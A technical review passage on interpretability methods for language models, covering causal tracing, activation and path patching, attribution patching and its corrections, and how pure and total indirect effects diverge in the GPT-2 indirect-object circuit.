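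The relationship was strongest when Hase and colleagues made the editing task resemble tracing by keeping the noise on the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, tracing helped by only about 3 points, and an editor would have done better to ignore it and always choose an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what other layers contributed. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so no single one would be best. But the edits in GPT-J worked from layer 1 to layer 25, a range that extends far beyond the middle layers.

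So ROME's success is weak evidence that tracing found where facts are stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make this point with a different behaviour, truthfulness. They started with 16 attention heads that probes had picked out from the 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to those heads improved the model's answers, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no effect. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as retraining the model without restricting the changes to particular heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own. Since editing any one of these five controls the behaviour equally well, the behaviour is not located in any single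 one of them.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agreed with the criticism of causal tracing but defended a different kind of localisation. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They suspected that this favours components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, and misses the ones that look the fact up. Editing the extracting components could leave the old fact in the model, where another question might still retrieve it. They searched for the lookup layers by studying intermediate steps. For facts about athletes, they trained probes to find the layers where information about a player's sport appears. For more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer, then measured which earlier MLP layers affect the answer through them.

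Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked about the facts in multiple-choice form or tried to retrain the model on the old facts. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than edits to the whole model. Hase and colleagues had mostly measured whether the model gives the new answer, which editing almost any layer can achieve. Location seems to matter more when the edit also has to remove the old fact.

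Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether tracing helps choose which layers to edit. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changed the layer that tracing identified from 16 to 12 or 20, which makes it hard to choose a single layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation across layers between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses tracing to choose where to edit, assigning formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule to early layers and specific instances of it to middle layers.

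### One operation, several names

Each line of research used its own terms. Vig and colleagues wrote about mediators and indirect effects, Geiger and colleagues about interchange interventions, and Meng and colleagues about causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues also call representation denoising. The term "activation patching" spread through work on circuits, the small groups of components that carry out a task. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) uses "interchange intervention" and notes that others call it activation patching, citing Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of how GPT-2 chooses the indirect object of a sentence.

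Some writers now treat the terms as synonyms. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives causal tracing as another name for causal mediation analysis, while Guo and colleagues describe causal tracing as repeated activation patching. However, activation patching is an operation, whereas causal mediation analysis is a theory that defines quantities patching can measure, such as the pure indirect effect. Causal tracing is an experiment that corrupts the subject with noise and uses patching to estimate that effect. An interchange intervention is the same operation as patching, and researchers studying causal abstraction use its result as evidence for or against a proposed algorithm.

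Mediation analysis existed for decades without patching, and patching can reveal things that an indirect effect does not express. Variengien and Winsor gave models a story followed by a question, then copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a run on another. When they used the right middle layer, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story. For example, if the first prompt's question is about the city and the second prompt's story is about Bob in Paris, the patched model answers "Paris", even if the second prompt's question is about the character's name. This worked well in 98 of the 106 model-task combinations they tested. The new answer shows that the copied state contained the question, while an indirect effect on the second prompt's original answer would show only that this answer had become less likely.

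Two groups have each proposed a framework to unify the field. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose causal abstraction and treat mediation analysis as the simple case in which the high-level model is a chain from input to mediator to output. A 2026 survey by Mueller and colleagues in *Computational Linguistics* starts from mediation instead. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal graphs that explain how intermediate computations mediate a model's outputs. In this account, searching for the variables of a proposed algorithm is one way to look for mediators.

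Neither framework covers all the research in the field. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and lack a shared theoretical basis, and that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, find features by correlation. They also distinguish three goals: explaining a behaviour, verifying a hypothesis about its mechanism, and finding a place to edit. Evidence for one goal does not necessarily serve another, as the dispute over causal tracing showed.

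The survey sorts studies by the kind of mediator they examine: whole layers, neurons and attention heads, or directions that combine many neurons. The choice of mediator limits what researchers can learn from a patch. If they replace a layer's entire output, at every position, with the output from another run, the model gives that run's answer, because all later computation depends on that output. Single neurons are more specific, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Directions can isolate a single concept, but there are infinitely many, so researchers have to train another model to find them. That model may pick up something the original network does not use.

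## How a patching experiment is carried out

A patching experiment on a language model starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. The clean prompt produces the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and the corrupted prompt does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which has three runs:

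1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved in step 1. Everything after that component computes as normal.
4. Compare the output of step 3 with the outputs of the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

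*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, still uses the same three runs. The two prompts normally have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

### An example: who gets the drink

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

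A simple corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. Let LD be logit(Mary) − logit(John). It is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Researchers usually report the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the two:

R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Then R = (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the gap. The numerator is the pure indirect effect and the denominator is the total effect. R is negative if the patch lowers LD below its corrupted value, and exceeds 1 if the patch raises LD above its clean value. For answers longer than one token, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) replaces each logit with the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and otherwise uses the same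 formula.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A simple rule that solves the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this rule and sorted them into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Function |
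|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | record that the preceding word is "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | produce a similar signal, using the record left by the previous token heads |
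| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word | move this signal to the last word, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last word | take over when the name movers are removed |

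The evidence for these functions comes partly from patching and partly from inspecting the heads. The name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are harder to explain, because they make the model worse at the task. They may keep it from being overconfident when it is wrong.

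To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the team patched in their outputs from other sentences. Without patching, the logit difference was 3.55. Outputs from a sentence with different names in the same arrangement lowered it to 2.45. Outputs from a sentence with the first two names in reverse order lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

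The team then tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences containing three different names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that such scores depend heavily on test details such as whether researchers replace entire heads or individual connections between them. The circuit omits the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues did not study in detail, but the model failed the task when they removed all MLPs after the first layer.

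The circuit also helped to predict an error, which is a different kind of evidence. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

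### Choosing the two prompts

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between it and "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark, while patching between it and an Italian version locates where the model represents the language. Neither pair would reveal the components that detect a statement about a location, because those components do the same thing on both prompts.

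For the sentence about Mary and John, they list several corruptions that trace different things:

- "Mary and John … Mary" changes both which name is the indirect object and where that name appeared.
- "John and Mary … Mary" changes the name but leaves the indirect object in first place.
- "Mary and John … Alice" removes the repetition, so it traces how the model recognises the task at all.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. The paper studies multiple-choice questions with two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the correct option's symbol and one that changes its content.

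Corrupting different tokens in the same sentence can give different results. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second "John", patching found just one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying several corruptions where the task allows it.

They mainly compared replacing a token with adding random noise to its starting vector, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, while token replacement produced a much weaker one. Across their settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper result.

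In GPT-2 small, token replacement also preserved the name-mover heads' attention pattern, with the two names swapping roles. Under noise, these heads split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, the correct name's logit recovered fully after replacement but not after noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information, and recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable substitute exists.

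The particular words in a single pair of prompts can also skew the result. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", a third of the usual difference between the answers. Running each pair again with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped cancels this bias.

### Direction and size of the patch

The procedure above is denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, and the corresponding score is the share of the gap that the patch removes:

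(LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

This numerator is the total indirect effect, so the two directions can give different answers when components interact. In their 2024 guide, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between them based on the experiment's purpose. To explore an unfamiliar behaviour, researchers can patch one component at a time between prompts that differ very little. To test a proposed circuit, they should noise everything outside it, using prompts that vary every property the circuit is supposed to handle.

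They also suggest starting with large units and moving to smaller ones. The largest commonly used unit is the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Nanda describes a sweep of this kind for a sentence about John and Mary. In the early layers, only patching the stream at the second mention of a name had a substantial effect. Around layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the effect moved to the last word without passing through the words in between. The sweep showed where the information travels but not what the model does with it, since the results would look the same if the heads copied the subject's name and a later layer detected the repetition.

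Smaller units are the output of an attention or MLP block, a single head, and a single neuron. Patching them is more informative but takes more runs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160 runs for one pair of prompts.

When no single layer has much effect, researchers sometimes patch a window of neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the summed effects. This may be because the layers work together, or because the joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result measures the effect of the whole window rather than that of its central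 layer.

### Choosing the metric

The logit difference has become the usual metric, for the reasons given earlier. Zhang and Nanda found another reason to prefer it to the probability of the correct answer, which is that a probability cannot fall below zero. In their corrupted runs, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which required a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they detected it only when they used the logit difference.

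The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that simply damages the model can make all answers about equally likely, which brings the difference close to zero. In the invented example above, that would give R = 0.25 even though the patch restored nothing. If the clean and corrupted values are equal and opposite, as they roughly are for this task, R would be 0.5. Researchers can catch this by looking at each answer's logit separately. As another safeguard, *Test, then Route* (2026) reports both R and how often a patch flips the answer, counting a flip only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

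Accuracy and rank change only when one answer overtakes another, so they miss partial effects and attribute the whole effect to whichever component causes the switch. The log-probability of the correct answer barely increases once the model is nearly certain of it. KL divergence measures how far the entire output distribution is from the clean one, so it registers every change, including those unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and relying most on the logit difference where the metrics disagree.

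### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. If patching an S-inhibition head changes the answer, the head might act on the output directly, or it might act through the name movers. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. To measure the effect of a sender, such as an S-inhibition head, on a receiver, such as the query of a name mover, they used four runs:

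1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a sentence with three unrelated names and save its activations.
3. Run the original sentence with the sender set to its value from step 2 and all other heads frozen at their values from step 1. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

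Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. The MLPs are not frozen, so routes through them count as direct.

The team used this method to work backwards through the circuit. They first patched the paths from each head to the logits, which identified the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they looked for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values and found the duplicate token and induction heads. Zhang and Nanda later missed many of these heads when they used ordinary patching, and concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

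Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Suppose a researcher believes that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes. To test this, the researcher replaces only the first x, the one inside both functions, with a different input. If the belief is right, the output will not change. Patching f₀ as a whole would not test this, because it would also change the second f₀(x), which reaches the output directly.

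Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model. According to the standard explanation, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it, with the help of one previous-token head. The paths in this explanation accounted for only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. After they revised the explanation, mainly by adding paths through other heads in the first layer, it accounted for 49%.

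### Attribution patching

Patching every component of a large model is often infeasible because each one needs its own run. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, AtP*). Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects together.

Let m(a) be the metric as a function of one activation a in the corrupted run, and let δ be the clean value of that activation minus the corrupted value. A Taylor expansion gives the exact effect of the patch as

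m(a + δ) − m(a) = δ·∇m(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

The gradient ∇m(a) measures how fast the metric changes as each number in a changes, and the Hessian H measures how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, so it treats the metric as linear between the corrupted and clean values. If m(a) = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3 and the estimate is 2.

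This method is faster because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. Two forward passes give the values of δ, so the method needs three passes in total instead of a separate run for each component. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

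In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where a patch makes a large change. Kramár and colleagues found two cases where the method misses important components. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would change where the head attends. A component's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide the component. Their version recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass, blocking one layer's gradients at a time. They recommend using the estimates to choose candidates and then actually patching them.

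*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the second-order term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, which depends on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In its measurements, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

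They propose adding the missing term. Calculating H in full would take far too much compute, but a second backward pass can give the product Hδ directly. For the function a² above, the corrected estimate is 2 + 1 = 3, which is exact. For large patches, the smaller terms matter too, so another version divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John.

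| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction worked well on the names task in GPT-2 and Llama, but much less well on facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error. In GPT-2, exact patching ranked head 4.11, a previous-token head, 7th in importance. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

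Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, to flag estimates that need correcting. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

The correction is less practical than it appears from these error rates. It takes two backward passes for each head, while an exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass, which requires less compute. The reliability score does not avoid the extra computation, because it contains the same second term as the correction. Exact patching therefore seems better for a short list of doubtful heads.

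In a follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that many of the estimation errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to all the estimates they have not checked. They use the rest of the computing budget to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The method also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model.

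A correction learned from the errors on some prompts can sometimes improve the average estimates for others. This correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two models, but raised it by 52% on the names task in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues also note that accurate estimates for individual components do not guarantee that those components together reproduce the behaviour.

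## What a patching score measures

When patching an attention head moves the logit difference by 2, we can say the head contributes 2 only if its effect doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Otherwise the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the total indirect effect (TIE) differ by the interaction (INT), and the score depends on which of the two the experiment measures. In transformers, the difference can be large enough to change which components seem to matter.

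### The route around every component

Causal theorists ran into this problem when they tried to measure effects along some paths but not others. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) use the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. To find how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, a researcher needs two values for pneumonia at once. The pneumonia patients get with AZT affects their survival directly, while the pneumonia they would have had without AZT determines which antibiotics they take. Even controlled experiments on every variable cannot, in general, determine this effect.

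Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, like sleep in the earlier aspirin example. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, the analysis must give pneumonia one value to block the first path and a different value to keep the second path open. This conflict arises only when a variable affects the outcome through both a blocked and an open path. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers, but in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. The same question about painkillers can therefore be answered.

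In a transformer, the witness is the residual stream, which feeds each head and also continues past it. If a researcher patches a head's clean output into the corrupted run, that output reflects the clean stream, but everything that went around the head reflects the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the routes around a component its bypass. A head's bypass is the stream plus the other heads in the same layer, while an MLP block's is the stream alone. Every head and MLP block has a bypass because every layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

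A network can run this mixed condition exactly, but the researcher has to choose which run the bypass comes from. Denoising leaves the bypass in its corrupted state, so its score equals PIE. Noising leaves the bypass in its clean state, so its score is PIE plus INT, which equals TIE (their "NIE").

### When the two scores diverge

Let z be the stream just after the component has added its output, and let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the later layers compute from it. Between the corrupted and clean runs, the component's output changes by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

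INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. Suppose that z is a single number and Ψ(z) = z². In the corrupted run z = 1, and the clean prompt adds δ_M = 1 through the component and δ_B = 2 through the bypass. Denoising moves z from 1 to 2, so PIE = 4 − 1 = 3. Noising moves it from 4 to 3, so TIE = 16 − 9 = 7. The second derivative of z² is 2, and the formula gives INT = 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which is the difference.

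The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass does not change between the prompts, or if the later layers respond linearly over that range. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with the size of each change and with the curvature of the later layers. Prompts that differ more therefore allow a larger interaction.

For subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation between PIE and TIE was 0.996, so it hardly matters which one a researcher uses. For the task with Mary and John, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family.

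### One head, two scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary-and-John task. The table shows averages for six heads from the circuit, in units of logit difference, with each head's rank in brackets.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
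| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Patching the clean output of head 9.9 into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than patching any other head does. Replacing the same output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Head 9.6, another name mover, ranks second by PIE, but its TIE is negative, so noising it slightly improves the model's performance. Someone who ran only the noising experiment would probably conclude that this head hurts the model.

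Ranking heads by PIE instead produces different errors. The corrupted prompts mention neither Mary nor John and repeat no name. Patching in head 9.9's clean output can still raise the logit for "Mary", because that output carries the name. An induction head's clean output only helps mark which name is repeated, and later heads cannot use that to raise the logit of a name that is not in the prompt. The circuit has 26 heads, and PIE ranks eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads outside the top 26, while TIE ranks all nine inside it. However, TIE gives lower ranks to the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, placing them between 15 and 128, while PIE places them between 4 and 12.

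PIE also varies a lot around these averages. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average.

### Why removing more heads can cost less

Interaction also occurs between groups of heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the circuit's 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, compared with only 3.68 when they noised all 144 heads. Noising all the heads produced the smaller fall on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

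Removing every head gives a logit difference 1.08 higher than removing only the circuit, because without the circuit, the other 118 heads still process the original sentence and push the model towards the wrong name. Replacing every head's output at every position removes this push. The two prompts in a pair end in the same word, so that word then has exactly the same residual stream as in the corrupted run, and the model should have little preference between the original names.

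With the circuit intact, however, removing the same 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. The gap between −1.44 and +1.08 is the interaction between the two groups, which enters the total drop as −2.52: 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68. Whether these heads help with the task therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing an important component can have little effect if later components change in response. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout, and called the top eight backup name movers. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy.

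McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that later layers can compensate for a disrupted layer even in a model trained without dropout. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

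Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in ordinary text too, after replacing single heads in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit with everything else held fixed, with the drop in that logit when they replaced the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect.

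Part of this repair involves no other component at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, and nothing else changes, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

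For example, if the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this mechanism. They warn that some of the rest may also be a side effect of putting the network in a state that no input would produce.

Another mechanism is erasure. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Erasure need not show up as interaction. If the later component always removes 70% of what it receives, denoising and noising both give 0.3x and INT is zero, even though the first component writes x. Patching does not answer a question McGrath and colleagues raise, which is whether responsibility for an output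 belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate once that layer is gone.

Erasure appears to be normal in many current models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This happened on nearly all tokens, with nothing removed, and enlarging a layer's output made the next layer correct it more. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where the best-known circuit was found, so results from GPT-2 may understate how much later layers cancel in newer models.

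The name "backup" also covers several kinds of behaviour. A head that takes over from the name movers should have a larger effect once they are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this and found almost no change for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that most resemble name movers. Head 10.2's TIE did rise, from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting performance (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). The negative name mover 10.7 changed more than all eight backup heads combined, from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the compensation in this circuit therefore seems to come from heads that stop hurting performance. Rushing and Nanda add that some backup heads move names in ordinary text even in the intact model.

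Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair when the goal is to find circuits. A circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, the important ones usually stand out by a wide margin, and 30% of a large effect is still visible. This argument is reasonable for typical heads but fails for some of the name movers. The noising score for head 9.9 is only 11% of the head's PIE, and the score for head 9.6 has the wrong sign.

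### AND, OR and sums

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between the two directions with logic gates. Imagine that two components, A and B, feed a third, and that both carry the right signal in the clean run and the wrong one in the corrupted run. Let the output be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. A's scores then depend on how the third component combines them:

| Combination | PIE of A | TIE of A | INT |
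|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both are needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum: each adds one half | ½ | ½ | 0 |

AND gates tend to arise where one head depends on an earlier one. Denoising A alone restores nothing in such a gate, because B is still corrupted. When two heads perform the same function in parallel, they tend to form an OR gate, and noising only A breaks nothing because B is still intact.

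*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure that searches for important connections by both noising and denoising. It assigns connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to sums. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, removing two connections from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing one from an OR gate did very little. As expected, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and the OR gates joined heads with the same function.

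The sorting depends on each search's cutoff for keeping connections. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, the procedure will label some sums as AND gates, so Chen and colleagues keep the same number in each direction. They acknowledge that the combined circuit reproduces the model's behaviour no better than one found by noising alone. However, it misses fewer redundant parts.

Some interactions don't fit the logic gates, and the sign of INT does not show which ones. Induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7 both have positive INT, which would suggest an AND gate. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 cuts the TIE of head 5.5 by about half, from 1.08 to 0.58, so heads 5.5 and 8.6 do work as an AND gate. But removing head 8.6 also halves the harm done by head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, and logic gates cannot represent a component that makes the answer worse.

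### Removing the interaction, reporting it or searching

Researchers can try to remove the interaction by using more similar prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the sentences by token replacement instead of using unrelated names, INT nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed. But all four induction heads, including head 5.5, which noising had ranked second, then dropped out of the top 26 because their contribution had consisted almost entirely of interaction. Patching a larger unit doesn't solve the problem either. Replacing the whole stream at every position leaves no bypass, and therefore no interaction, but the model then gives the other run's answer.

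A second option is to report both PIE and TIE. This takes two patched runs per component instead of one, since all components share the same clean and corrupted runs. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that epidemiologists should treat the interaction, INT, as informative rather than a nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view for neural networks. In GPT-2 small, INT is negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that detect the repeated name, so it reflects what the heads do. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check this only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out those functions by hand. INT also measures a head's interaction with its whole bypass, so it does not identify the other components involved.

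Identifying components that compensate for each other requires patching them in combination. In one task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the MLP block in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891), because each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

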